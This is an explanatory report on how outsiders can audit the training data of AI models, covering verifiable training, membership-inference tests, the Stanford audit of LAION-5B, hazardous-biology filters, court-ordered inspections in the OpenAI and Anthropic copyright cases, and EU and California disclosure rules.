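The program must start from random weights, because if it loads an existing model, the statement does not cover the data used to train that model. The developer has to set up attestation before training, so it cannot help with models that already exist.

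Tools for verifiable training are immature. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* lists one, AICert, but says it was still under development in August 2025 and unfit for production use. No developer appears to have published an attestation covering the full training of a large language model.

### Statistical tests of what a model has seen

Membership inference needs no preparation, so an auditor can use it on any model. The auditor can also use it to look for documents the developer never disclosed, by testing whether the model behaves as if it had trained on texts that are absent from the committed corpus.

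The tests are weak on single documents. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 of them on open models with public training data and up to 32 billion parameters. The study closely matched texts in the training data with texts left out of it, by wording and, where possible, by date and quality. The best tests had an AUC of 0.68. AUC is the chance that an included text gets a higher score than an excluded one, and guessing would give 0.5. Results improved as models grew to 13 billion parameters, then levelled off.

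*Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports that stronger tests can succeed on language models, but they require training many "reference" models for comparison, which is often too expensive.

Dataset inference pools the evidence from many documents. If the errors on each document were independent and followed a bell curve, averaging the scores of 25 documents would raise an AUC of 0.68 to about 0.99. But averaging does not remove a bias that all 25 share. When Shi and colleagues used poorly matched sets of included and excluded texts, scores moved by as much as 0.42. A test might then respond to the age or style of a publisher's articles, whether or not the model had trained on them.

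The best recent results for whole datasets are on tabular data. Wahdany, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models*, reached an AUC of up to 0.99, but only on some models. According to *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025), this kind of test on text needs labelled examples from inside and outside the training data. A committed corpus can supply the examples from inside, which gives an auditor a large advantage over a publisher testing the model without access to its training data.

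The developer also has to run the test on the right model. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses zero-knowledge proofs to show how well a committed model predicts text that the auditor chose after the commitment, without revealing the model's weights. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model and a 512-token passage. The auditor still has to judge whether the score means the model was trained on the passage.

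| Method | What the auditor sees | Cost | Largest model tried | Does it catch undisclosed data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of training data | Data, code and checkpoints | 1.3% of training, plus retraining | 1 billion parameters | Large additions only |
| Exact replay | Data and weights for the replayed steps | Training about 5 times slower, plus the replay | 1.6 billion in full; 14 billion for fine-tuning | Yes, in the steps replayed |
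| Zero-knowledge proof | The answer and the architecture | About 1,000 times the training step | 13 billion, fine-tuning only | Yes, in the steps proved |
| Attested training | Fingerprints and the training program | Low next to a zero-knowledge proof | No large run published | Yes, if it covers the whole run |
| Statistical tests | The model's predictions | Low, unless the test needs reference models | 32 billion | Sometimes, if the auditor guesses what is missing |

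According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), proving that a developer did not use a given dataset is an unsolved problem. A low score on a statistical test does not prove that the dataset was unused.

### Invoices, logs and interviews

For most existing models, nobody made a commitment before training or prepared the run for exact replay, so an auditor has to rely mainly on statistical tests and the kinds of evidence that investigators use in other industries.

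An auditor can use training logs for a simple check on the amount of data. The model that Donaghy and colleagues trained used about 3.1 million tokens per step for its first 4 billion tokens, 4.7 million per step for the next 356 billion, and 9.4 million per step for the last 40 billion. At those rates, 400 billion tokens take almost exactly the 80,957 steps they report, and their corpus of 450 billion tokens was large enough that no repeats were needed. If a developer with similar logs showed an auditor only 300 billion tokens, it would have to explain where the other 100 billion came from. It might have used some documents twice, and if so, the record of the data order should confirm it.

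Storage logs can record when someone copied a dataset to the training machines or deleted it. A dishonest developer could falsify its own logs before sealing them in a hash tree, which only prevents later changes. Records held by others are harder for the developer to fake. A publisher has its own copy of a licensing contract, a cloud company knows how much storage it billed for, and a website's server log may show how many pages the developer's crawler fetched. If a site recorded two million visits from the crawler and the corpus contains none of its pages, the auditor can ask to see the filter that removed them. A similar comparison exposed Facebook's error.

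Interviews can uncover data that a random sample would almost certainly miss. An engineer may remember a folder of biology papers that makes up a millionth of the corpus, and where it is stored. The auditor should speak separately to the people who bought, filtered and mixed the data, ask each to name every source they remember, and compare the lists with the committed corpus. Employees may be afraid to contradict their employer, so the interviews should be confidential, with legal protection for those who speak and penalties for those who lie. Because memory is unreliable, the auditor should check the storage logs for any folder an employee names.

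## Data that is unlawful or dangerous to view

Most of the audits described so far end with a person reading some of the documents. Viewing images of child sexual abuse is a crime for almost everyone, including accredited researchers. Reading about how to make a pathogen more dangerous is usually legal, but each additional reader adds to the danger. Auditors need ways to examine both kinds of material with few or no people looking at it.

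### How Stanford audited LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of 5.8 billion links to images on the web, with captions. Its makers, the German non-profit LAION, had filtered it before release and had given each image a score for how likely it was to be sexually explicit. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory checked it for abuse images. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, combined several methods, none of which required his team to view an illegal image:

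1. The team used LAION's scores to choose which links to test first.
2. It sent those links to PhotoDNA, a service that reduces an image to a fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images.
3. It searched the dataset for images similar to the matches. In one segment, 27 matches led to 2,773 further results, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*.
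4. It sent suspected links to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), which confirmed them where it could.

404 Media reported that the team found 3,226 suspected images and that outside bodies confirmed 1,008 of them. The confirmed images make up about one link in 5.8 million. An auditor sampling at random would have needed about 17 million links for a 95% chance of including at least one confirmed image.

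The audit was easier because LAION-5B contains only links, so the team could pass on the links without holding any images. A developer usually has the image files and can't lawfully hand them to an auditor, so the matching would have to run on the developer's own machines or in a sealed environment there. The list of fingerprints also needs protection, since an offender could use it to find out which images would escape detection.

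### The withdrawal and the cleaned version

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023. It complained that it had learned of the findings from a Bloomberg journalist only a day before publication, although Stanford had known about the links for weeks or months.

In August 2024, LAION (2024) released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of LAION-5B. Thanks to an earlier security project, LAION already had a fingerprint of every image, so it could compare the fingerprints with lists from C3P, Stanford and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, without opening any links.

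| Source of the list | Fingerprints on the list | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
| C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Stanford | 3,114 | 1,714 |

The matches add up to more than the 2,236 links LAION removed, presumably because the lists overlap. Stanford's short list probably had so many matches because it came from an investigation of this dataset.

If LAION had removed only the links to suspected abuse images, anyone with both versions of the dataset could have compared them to get a list of those links. LAION avoided this by also removing about 65 million other images that had very high scores and suspicious keywords. The suspected links make up about one in 29,000 of the images removed.

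The new version did not change models already trained on the old one. Thiel praised the clean-up but called for "tainted models" to be withdrawn, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The company Runway ML took down an old version of the image generator Stable Diffusion the same week.

### What fingerprint matching misses

LAION used exact fingerprints, which change completely if someone crops an image or saves it in another format. PhotoDNA uses "perceptual" fingerprints, which are similar for similar images, so it can recognise many altered copies. Neither kind can find an image that nobody has catalogued.

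The lists also differ greatly. An auditor with only the IWF's list would have found 18 of the 2,236 links, or less than 1%, and might have concluded that the dataset was nearly clean. With only C3P's list, the auditor would have found about half. LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on the number of links to abuse images known to its partners, because many of the links were probably dead, but the dataset could also contain abuse images that the partners don't know about.

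British border officers face the same limit when they scan travellers' phones. According to the UK Government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a scan takes about 15 seconds and alerts the officer to a match without showing the image. But the scan finds only files already in a police database, so it misses new images.

New images are a growing share of the problem. The IWF found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Rules that the British regulator Ofcom finalised in November would make large platforms look for material with no known fingerprint, but only in content that users share publicly (Martin, 2026, *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*). Classifiers can look for such material, but they make mistakes, so someone with legal authority has to check what they flag. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our approach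 to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* lists reliable detection in training data as an unsolved technical problem.

An audit report should name the lists the auditors used, their dates and the type of fingerprint. "No matches" is a useful finding, but it doesn't show that the corpus is free of abuse images.

### Who may test or hold illegal images

Most American institutions, including Thiel's team, cannot legally view abuse images even to verify a match. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* says developers in Britain were also "legally blocked" from testing whether their own models could produce such images, or faced serious legal risk if they did, so they could not tell when their safeguards failed.

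The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law in April, allows ministers to create a defence for authorised testers. Ministers could authorise AI developers and charities such as the IWF, according to the UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. They could also charge fees, suspend a tester, and set conditions, with any breach a crime punishable by a fine.

This power came into force on 29 June 2026, but it does not authorise anyone by itself. Ministers must first write regulations and get Parliament's approval, and they do not appear to have published any yet. Until regulations authorise it, a developer that runs such a test risks prosecution.

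Even then, the scheme may not help auditors of training data much. It covers activities "in the course of, or in connection with, testing technology" to find out whether the technology can create illegal material. An auditor who was testing an image generator could argue that checking its training images was connected with the test. An auditor who examined a corpus without testing a model would have a weaker case. Stanford's arrangement remains safer. The auditor designs the search, software does the matching, and a body that already has legal authority confirms the results.

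### Tiers of biological data

Biological data has no comparable list of forbidden files. The same paper can help one reader make a vaccine and another do harm, so proposals in this field grade data by how dangerous it is instead of banning it. In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the US National Academies identified a shortage of suitable data as a major obstacle to designing new viruses with AI, which makes access to new data a natural thing to control.

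In February 2026, researchers writing in *Science* proposed five "Biosecurity Data Levels" modelled on laboratory safety levels. Most biological data would stay open to everyone. Controls would tighten for the small share that links a pathogen's genetics to dangerous traits, and users of the most sensitive data would have to pass vetting and work in a secure research facility.

The levels suit experimental results, because a laboratory knows what it has measured. Text from the web is unlabelled, so a developer must run a filter over it before assigning levels. Assigning a level to each document could also understate the danger of a collection, since a thousand ordinary papers on one subject may be more useful together than any one alone.

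Some developers already filter this material out. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that it had removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a training corpus. This cut a model's advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge by about a third, with no significant loss on ordinary tasks. OpenAI said the same month that it had filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for its open-weight gpt-oss models, using filters built for GPT-4o. But auditors can't determine what a filter missed by testing the finished model.

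### How an outsider can check a filter

An auditor can start with the developer's report of how many documents entered each stage of the filter, how many the filter flagged and how many it removed. In O'Brien and colleagues' filter, the keyword list sent about 9% of the main corpus to a second check. If a developer with a similar design reports 0.5%, its keyword list may be too short, or its corpus may contain less science.

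An auditor can use labelled documents to measure what a filter misses, as with a search. Suppose specialists choose 300 hazardous documents that the developer has not seen, and an independent operator runs the filter on a copy of the corpus that includes them. If the filter removes all 300, the auditor can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of similar documents. If it removes 285, it misses about 5%. At that rate, a filter that removed 40,000 hazardous documents from the real corpus would have left about 2,100 behind.

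The operator should not give the examples to the developer, which could adjust the filter to catch those documents and little else. Harmless stand-ins, like the agents in EleutherAI and OpenMined's trial, make the test safer to run. But the test can overstate how well the filter works if the stand-ins are easier to recognise than the material they replace.

Finally, a specialist with security clearance can read some of what the filter kept, starting with documents that scored just below the cutoff. Suppose the specialist reads 400 of 20,000 such documents at random and finds two hazardous ones. The best estimate is 100 in the whole group, but with only two found, the true number could be anywhere from about 12 to 360. The specialist should also read a sample of what the filter removed, because a filter that discards half of ordinary virology would still do well on the other tests.

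### When the audit's results are dangerous

The most dangerous list an audit could produce is a list of documents the filter missed, because many of them are probably still on the public web and no developer's filter has caught them. A good set of search terms is nearly as dangerous, since it condenses what a specialist knows about where to look. The filter itself is also nearly as dangerous, because anyone who had it could run it over the web and collect the documents it flags.

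In *Can you release a list of all images that were filtered out*, posted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, jrtayloriv requested the identifiers of everything removed from a LAION dataset in order to train models on "the missing information". The request was for adult images, not illegal ones, but someone looking for illegal material would want the same kind of list.

Auditors can limit this leak in several ways:

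| Measure | What it protects | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Split roles, so that one person writes the search terms and another reads the results without seeing web addresses | No one person has both the terms and the locations | The reader's discoveries can't easily improve the search |
| Cleared specialists only | Few people see the material, and they know much of it already | There are not many of them, and most depend on governments or laboratories for work |
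| Results in bands, such as "1 to 10" or "over 100" | The exact size of the problem | The list itself still exists |
| Destroying the list and the search index afterwards | Both are safe from later theft | Nobody can check the finding |

Split roles and destruction help most because they apply to the list itself. Reporting counts in bands matters less, since someone who wants to do harm gains little from learning that a corpus contains 14 dangerous documents rather than "11 to 100". A regulator, however, might need the exact figure to see whether a filter had improved.

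The auditor can avoid most of the drawback of destroying the list by making it reproducible. If the developer has committed to the corpus with a hash tree, one body can keep the search terms while the developer keeps the corpus. In a dispute, a second cleared team can run the search again and recover the same list. But illegal images may be evidence of a crime, so the developer should report them and ask the authorities before deleting anything.

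### Does secrecy protect bad filters?

LAION argues that open datasets are safer because anyone can inspect them, and its own case supports this. It had filtered LAION-5B before release and believed the filters worked. An outsider found the abuse images only because the dataset was public. A company with a private corpus could have made the same mistake, and nobody outside the company would know. A careless developer benefits even more from secrecy about hazardous biology, because it can refuse every question about its filter on the ground that the answer would be dangerous.

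But LAION-5B was public for about 21 months before the audit, and anyone could download the links in that time. LAION could ask people to delete their copies but could not force them to. If the dataset had included a document explaining how to cause an epidemic, removing it after 21 months would have been far too late. The audit needed only one capable team, some lists of fingerprints and a body with the authority to confirm the matches, and a controlled audit of a private corpus could have all of these.

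The danger of this material justifies hiding the flagged documents, the search terms and the filter's weights, but it is a much weaker reason to hide the share of hazardous documents the filter misses. An attacker who learned that the miss rate was 5% might decide the model was worth probing, but could also find that out by probing it. A developer that says it has removed hazardous material should let a cleared outsider measure the miss rate and report it, at least as a range.

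## Inspection ordered by courts and regulators

Developers can refuse most of the audits described so far, but they have much less choice once somebody sues them. In American civil cases, each side can make the other disclose relevant evidence before trial through a process called discovery. Since 2024, authors and newspapers suing for copyright infringement have used discovery to get access to training data at OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. European regulators can also demand data, but most of their powers are new.

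### The terms of inspection

In autumn 2024 a magistrate judge in California adopted inspection terms that a group of authors had agreed with OpenAI, according to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024). The authors, who included Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates, could send representatives to a secure room at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters. The computer there was not connected to the internet or any shared network. Visitors could take notes but could not bring in electronic devices or copy the data. Futurism reported that OpenAI had never let outsiders view its training data before.

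The New York Times and several other newspapers sued OpenAI and Microsoft in New York. The most detailed public terms in that case cover Microsoft's data, which was for post-training, the later stages that shape how a finished model responds. They appear in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025):

- **Visitors.** The newspapers must name each person five business days before that person's first visit. Everyone shows photo identification and signs a log.
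- **Equipment.** The data is on a secured laptop in a secure room. Phones, cameras and storage devices stay outside. With notice, automated searches can run overnight.
- **Software.** The newspapers can ask for their own search tools with seven days' notice, and Microsoft cannot unreasonably refuse.
- **Notes.** Visitors can write down the number of hits, file sizes and match scores, but cannot copy any of the data into their notes or encrypt them.
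- **Monitoring.** Microsoft can watch from outside the room, but only to prevent copying.
- **Extracts.** The newspapers can request limited extracts for court papers. Microsoft has seven business days to supply them or object, and the judge settles any dispute that remains.

The data and the notes are "attorneys' eyes only", the strictest tier of the court's protective order, which sets who may see confidential evidence. Normally only the outside lawyers, their experts and the court may see material in this tier. The client's own staff may not, so a newspaper's editors could not read what its lawyers had found. Everyone who inspects the data signs a non-disclosure agreement, and a judge can punish anyone who breaks the order.

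Under these rules, the newspapers' experts could leave each evening with any counts they had written down, and needed Microsoft's approval only to take out the text itself. Statistical offices are stricter about counts, and check each total before a census researcher can take it out. An expert could record the composition of the data in an afternoon, and only the protective order would stop that information from spreading. That risk is reasonable with lawyers, whose careers depend on obeying judges, but it would be greater with auditors who might work for a rival developer next year.

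### Three weeks in OpenAI's data

The Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 and first asked for records about training data the following February. OpenAI says it made the data available in early June, but the two sides did not agree on terms until 4 October. Inspection began that month, nearly eight months after the first request. The newspapers blamed OpenAI for the delay, while OpenAI said the final terms were effectively the ones it had offered months earlier.

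A joint letter from the newspapers and OpenAI, dated 1 November 2024 and filed the next day, gives both sides' accounts of the first three weeks. The data was hundreds of terabytes of text. The newspapers said they had nearly a dozen interruptions in the first week, and that OpenAI had refused to install some of their software and had shut down searches they had left running. OpenAI replied that the newspapers' experts had overloaded the system with badly written searches, and that the trouble stopped once the experts managed the load better. It also said the newspapers had requested hundreds of irrelevant tools, including some that did not exist.

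By then the newspapers' lawyers and experts had spent 27 person-days on the inspection and found millions of the newspapers' works. They did not know how many more there were, so they asked the judge to make OpenAI identify the works itself. OpenAI objected that the newspapers' formal requests covered nearly 20 million works and would require it to give almost 500 million separate answers. It had offered to run some of the searches itself, but said the newspapers had not sent the details it needed.

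Both sides accepted that the searches had produced millions of hits, so the inspection established that OpenAI's datasets held the newspapers' work on a large scale. It did not produce a full count in those three weeks, and it could not determine whether the copying was lawful or how often ChatGPT repeated the articles to users.

### The lost search results

On 14 November, OpenAI's engineers erased the newspapers' programs and search results from one of the two virtual machines (computers simulated in software) it had provided. *OpenAI accidentally deleted potential evidence in NY Times copyright lawsuit* reports that the newspapers had spent more than 150 hours searching since the start of the month. OpenAI recovered most of the files, but without the original folder structure and file names, and the newspapers said the results were no longer reliable. In *NYT To OpenAI*, Karpan (2024)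 puts the loss at a week's worth of results. MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe* reports that the newspapers' lawyers told the judge they had no reason to believe the erasure was deliberate.

OpenAI denied that any evidence had been lost. It said the newspapers had asked it to change the machine's configuration, and that this change had removed the folder structure and some file names from a drive meant for temporary storage. eWeek reports that the newspapers had to redo the work at considerable cost.

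Under either account, the developer ran the machine that held its opponent's work. An independent operator would have avoided the argument over blame, and a sealed backup of the search results would have saved the work. The inspectors could not make their own backup because the rules against copying stopped them from taking the files away.

### Did OpenAI already have a search tool?

The judge had arranged the inspection partly because OpenAI said in September 2024 that it had no efficient way to search the data itself. In a July 2026 motion, News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that this was untrue. They say an OpenAI project called Giraffe, which aimed to stop its models from reproducing copyrighted text, had already built tools that searched the training datasets for their articles. They base this on an OpenAI employee's testimony in April 2026, at a second deposition that the court ordered because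 he had been poorly prepared for the first.

These are one side's allegations, and the public version of the motion hides much of the testimony. OpenAI told the court on 14 August that the newspapers had mischaracterised events and were complaining about routine practices, according to *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey's, 2026). The judge does not appear to have ruled yet.

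If the newspapers are right, much of the time they spent on the inspection was unnecessary. They learned about the tools only because a court could compel a witness to testify. Most auditors have no such power, so the terms of an audit should require the developer to disclose any earlier searches of the corpus and the tools it used for them, and should set a penalty for false answers.

Inspectors also cannot examine data that no longer exists. In a letter to the same court, OpenAI (2025) said it had removed two datasets, Books1 and Books2, in July 2022. The letter was part of a dispute with authors over books from LibGen, a pirate library. OpenAI said that the last model it had trained on such data was GPT-3.5, which ChatGPT no longer offered. The authors therefore had to rely on other evidence of what the datasets contained.

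### Orders to hand data over

Courts have sometimes ordered companies to hand over data rather than only allow its inspection. In the California authors' case, OpenAI offered to provide 20,000 words from a dataset called English Colang, arguing that producing all of it would be burdensome and would put it on a less secure system. The judge ordered OpenAI to produce the whole dataset, according to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025). The judge also kept the dataset's size and technical details secret, and told both sides to file a stronger security plan under seal.

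In New York, the dispute moved from training data to ChatGPT's logs, the records of what users asked and how it replied. The newspapers wanted to use the logs to find out how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. In May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to keep logs it would otherwise delete, and the two sides agreed to end that requirement in the autumn. The newspapers asked for a sample of 120 million conversations and accepted 20 million as a first step. In November OpenAI (2025) proposed to search the sample and provide only the relevant conversations. The magistrate judge ordered it to provide the whole sample with users' identities removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026, as Berg reported in *OpenAI Told To Produce 20M ChatGPT Logs In Copyright Case* (2026).

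The newspapers say in their motion that the first version of the conversation sample arrived in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, about 950 per conversation, and that the magistrate judge called it "unusable". A version with fewer redactions followed on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. They also say OpenAI had replaced about a tenth of the conversations in the sample, partly because it had deleted some of the originals. According to the Free Speech Center, OpenAI has defended its limits on sharing logs as a way to protect users who have nothing to do with the case.

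Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, dating from before it began filtering out copied text. Two months later OpenAI said that 78 million of the conversations the newspapers wanted had been on the inspection machine since April 2025, which the newspapers said they had not known. Inspectors can overlook even a very large dataset if nobody gives them a list of the available data.

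By July 2026 the newspapers had counted at least 14 motions, 11 hearings and six court-ordered settlement conferences in their disputes over this evidence. Few regulators or non-profit auditors could afford that much litigation.

### Anthropic's terms

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Training Data and Source Code Inspection* (2025) sets out similar terms, which Anthropic and a group of authors agreed to in February 2025. The inspection would take place in a secure room at Anthropic's San Francisco offices or another site it chose, on computers without internet access. Visitors could not bring in phones or cameras. When asked for an extract, Anthropic had five business days to supply it or object.

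Three differences would be useful in any audit. The computers had to contain a directory of the training data with short descriptions of its layout, which could have prevented the confusion over the 78 million conversations. They also came with Python and standard packages for analysing data and text, so the experts could start work without negotiating over every tool. Training data had its own confidentiality tier, separate from source code, so the two sides could set rules to suit it.

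The terms also said that Anthropic's lawyers should not review the authors' notes, even though Anthropic supplied the computer for writing them. This gives inspectors some protection against revealing what they are looking into, but it depends on the developer following the rule. The authors and Anthropic settled in September 2025, so the evidence from the inspection was never tested at trial.

### What the EU's AI Act allows

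The European Union's AI Act gives outsiders three kinds of access to information about training data, and the public gets the least detail. Developers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. In the European Commission's template, developers list the main datasets and the top 10% of the websites they scraped, ranked by how much content came from each. They report the total amount of text only as a very broad range, such as 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

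This duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duty began have until August 2027 to comply.

Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that describes where their training data came from and how they selected and filtered it, with an exception for some open models. The European Commission can demand this documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. If the information is not enough, or if the Commission suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model and appoint independent experts to help. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

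The power to evaluate expressly covers access to the model, including its source code, but does not mention the training corpus. The Commission could argue that all or part of the corpus counts as further information it needs. A developer would probably reply that the documentation is sufficient. By early December 2026, the Commission had held these powers for only four months, which is too short to judge how they work in practice.

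National regulators have the clearest right to see the data when a system is high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. They can demand full access to the datasets used to train, validate and test such a system, remotely if appropriate, as far as their work requires it. But a company that builds a recruitment tool on another developer's language model may hold only its fine-tuning data. The model's developer keeps the much larger corpus, and a national regulator that cannot get what it needs from that developer has to ask the Commission's AI Office for help.

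The high-risk rules were originally due to apply to most of these systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. On that timetable, regulators may have to wait another year or more to use the power.

Officials and experts who receive information under the Act must protect trade secrets. They can request only what is strictly necessary for their work, must keep it secure, and must delete it when they no longer need it. These duties weaken the argument that giving a regulator the data amounts to giving it to competitors. However, once a regulator has deleted its copy, it can recheck a disputed finding only if the developer has made a commitment to the corpus and supplies the same data again.

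### The researcher route in the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act lets independent researchers obtain unpublished data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can use the data only to study "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, public health or children.

The researcher applies through an online portal, either to the regulator in their own country or to the one in the country where the company is based. The company's regulator is usually Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. The regulator checks that the researcher belongs to a research organisation, has no commercial interests in the work and can keep the data secure. If it approves the application, it sends the company a formal request. The company can object that it does not have the data or that access would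 expose trade secrets or create a serious security risk, but it must propose another way to meet the request. The regulator then decides.

Researchers can get access through a data feed or a secure processing environment, and companies must document the data's structure and any changes to it, according to HAKOM's *Verified Researchers and Data Access*. The Irish regulator can end access if a researcher no longer meets the conditions, Mondaq reports.

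This design solves several problems from earlier sections. An outside body chooses the researchers and settles disputes, and the company cannot refuse a project on the grounds that it might be embarrassing. But the process, which opened in October 2025, has been very slow. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that by May 2026 researchers had filed almost 50 requests and nobody had obtained any data. That month the Commission and national regulators met the companies to help the first requests progress.

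In September Katrin Weller, of the German research institute GESIS, told a conference that regulators still had not approved any applications. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises her talk. Regulators examine applications closely and ask several rounds of questions. Researchers need a data management plan, a privacy risk assessment and recognised security standards, and must apply separately for each platform. They also have to guess what data a company holds, because companies' published catalogues are superficial. The scheme had run for nearly 11 months without admitting a researcher, which is longer than the US Census Bureau normally takes to approve a project and complete a background check.

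In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Newly listed services have four months to comply, so the data-access rules should begin to apply to ChatGPT around December. No one has tested whether those rules cover its training corpus. A researcher could argue that the corpus is needed to explain a risk, such as biased answers about an election. OpenAI could reply that the Commission listed ChatGPT as a search engine, and that the AI Act governs the model's training.

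### California's disclosure law

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems available to people in the state to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover 12 subjects, including the types of data, whether the data include personal information or copyrighted works, and how the developer cleaned them.

Elon Musk's xAI sued to block California's training data law just before it took effect. The company argued that training datasets are trade secrets that are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It said that the law, by forcing disclosure, would take its property in violation of the Fifth Amendment and compel speech in violation of the First.

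On 5 March 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He accepted that xAI had the right to sue but found its trade-secret claim too abstract, according to PPC Land. To succeed, xAI had to show that the particular information it would have to disclose was a trade secret. The law firm Jones Walker points out that the judge found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and did not declare the law constitutional. xAI's appeal to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, was still under way at the end of October.

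Other developers have published summaries with very little detail. OpenAI's summary lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. Orr (2026) observes in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that a copyright holder cannot tell from this summary whether OpenAI used their work. Orr adds that even a complete list of contents would not explain why a developer chose or removed something. That is a fair criticism, although an outsider who knew the contents could at least ask about a particular choice.

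### Public summaries or inspection?

| Route | Who sees the detail | What they can check |
|---|---|---|
| California summary | Everyone | Which broad types of data the developer says it used |
| EU public summary | Everyone | Whether a large website is on the developer's list |
| EU request to a model developer | The Commission | The developer's records of its sources and filters |
| EU access for high-risk systems | National regulators | The datasets themselves |
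| Digital Services Act | Approved researchers | Data relevant to a systemic risk, if the regulator agrees |
| Court inspection | The opponent's lawyers and experts | Whether particular works are in the data |

A public summary is cheap and available to people who cannot afford a lawsuit. A small publisher can look for its website on a list in a few minutes. But readers have to trust the developer that the summary is accurate, and the developer may still have scraped a website that is missing from a list of the top 10%. Inspection can find a specific article in a dataset, but it costs far more, and the public usually cannot see the evidence.

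xAI told the court that California's law hands competitors a "roadmap" for building its models, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. This would be a strong objection to publishing a full list of sources with their proportions and the filtering rules, but it is weak against the summaries that developers have actually published under the law. A rival learns almost nothing from reading that OpenAI uses public web pages and licensed data.

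The objection is also weaker against inspection, because the people who see the detail are bound to secrecy and can be kept away from competitors. The remaining danger is that one of them leaks it. NTIA, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, concluded in *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) that outside access can put trade secrets and personal data at risk, and that the answer is to vet researchers and to limit and monitor what they can do.

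The two approaches would work better together. If a developer publishes the list of websites that the EU template requires, an inspector could run a program that ranks the websites in the corpus by size, compares the ranking with the published list and reports only whether they match. The public would then have a list that had been checked, and competitors would learn nothing beyond what the developer had already published. The inspector would still need proof that the corpus was the one used in training.

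Regulators could also reduce the cost by keeping staff at the developer between audits. One response to NTIA cited the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which keeps a team of examiners inside each major bank in the city. A resident team at an AI developer would already know the data and search tools, so it would not have to spend months negotiating terms for each new question. The regulator would need to rotate its staff, because examiners who spend years at one company may become reluctant to criticise it.

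## Who decides what the auditor may publish

In a lawsuit, a judge settles disputes over what inspectors may take out of a developer's secure room. When a developer invites the auditor in, there is usually no judge, and the developer checks the results itself.

Unlike a statistical office, a developer that checks an auditor's output has a stake in the findings, so its power to remove secrets also lets it remove findings that embarrass it. Readers can't tell whether a missing sentence contained a secret or an embarrassing finding.

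Findings about training data are especially hard to separate from trade secrets, because a finding about a corpus is often a fact about its composition. Suppose an auditor writes in a draft that 4% of a corpus came from a pirate library. A regulator needs to know this, but a rival could also use it to learn how much the developer relied on books. The developer could truthfully call the sentence a trade secret and delete it.

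### What OpenAI and Anthropic wanted

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence". But in October *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its sources were two unnamed people familiar with the talks.

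The talks were about "embedded" evaluators, who work inside the company. According to Reuters, the companies feared these evaluators would take secrets to rivals. They discussed having their own staff watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Another person told Reuters that the secrets a developer most wants to protect can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

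Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, summarises the companies' replies. Anthropic said the account did not fit all its work. Evaluators who have experience working with the company choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but Anthropic reserves the right to review and approve a new firm's reports until the firm is familiar with its models. OpenAI denied wanting approval over entire reports. It said it usually cut confidential details, and that evaluators were free to disclose any large cuts.

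Two unnamed sources are weak evidence, but Anthropic's reply confirms the main point for new firms. A company with the right to approve a report has editorial control over it, even if it plans to give up that right later.

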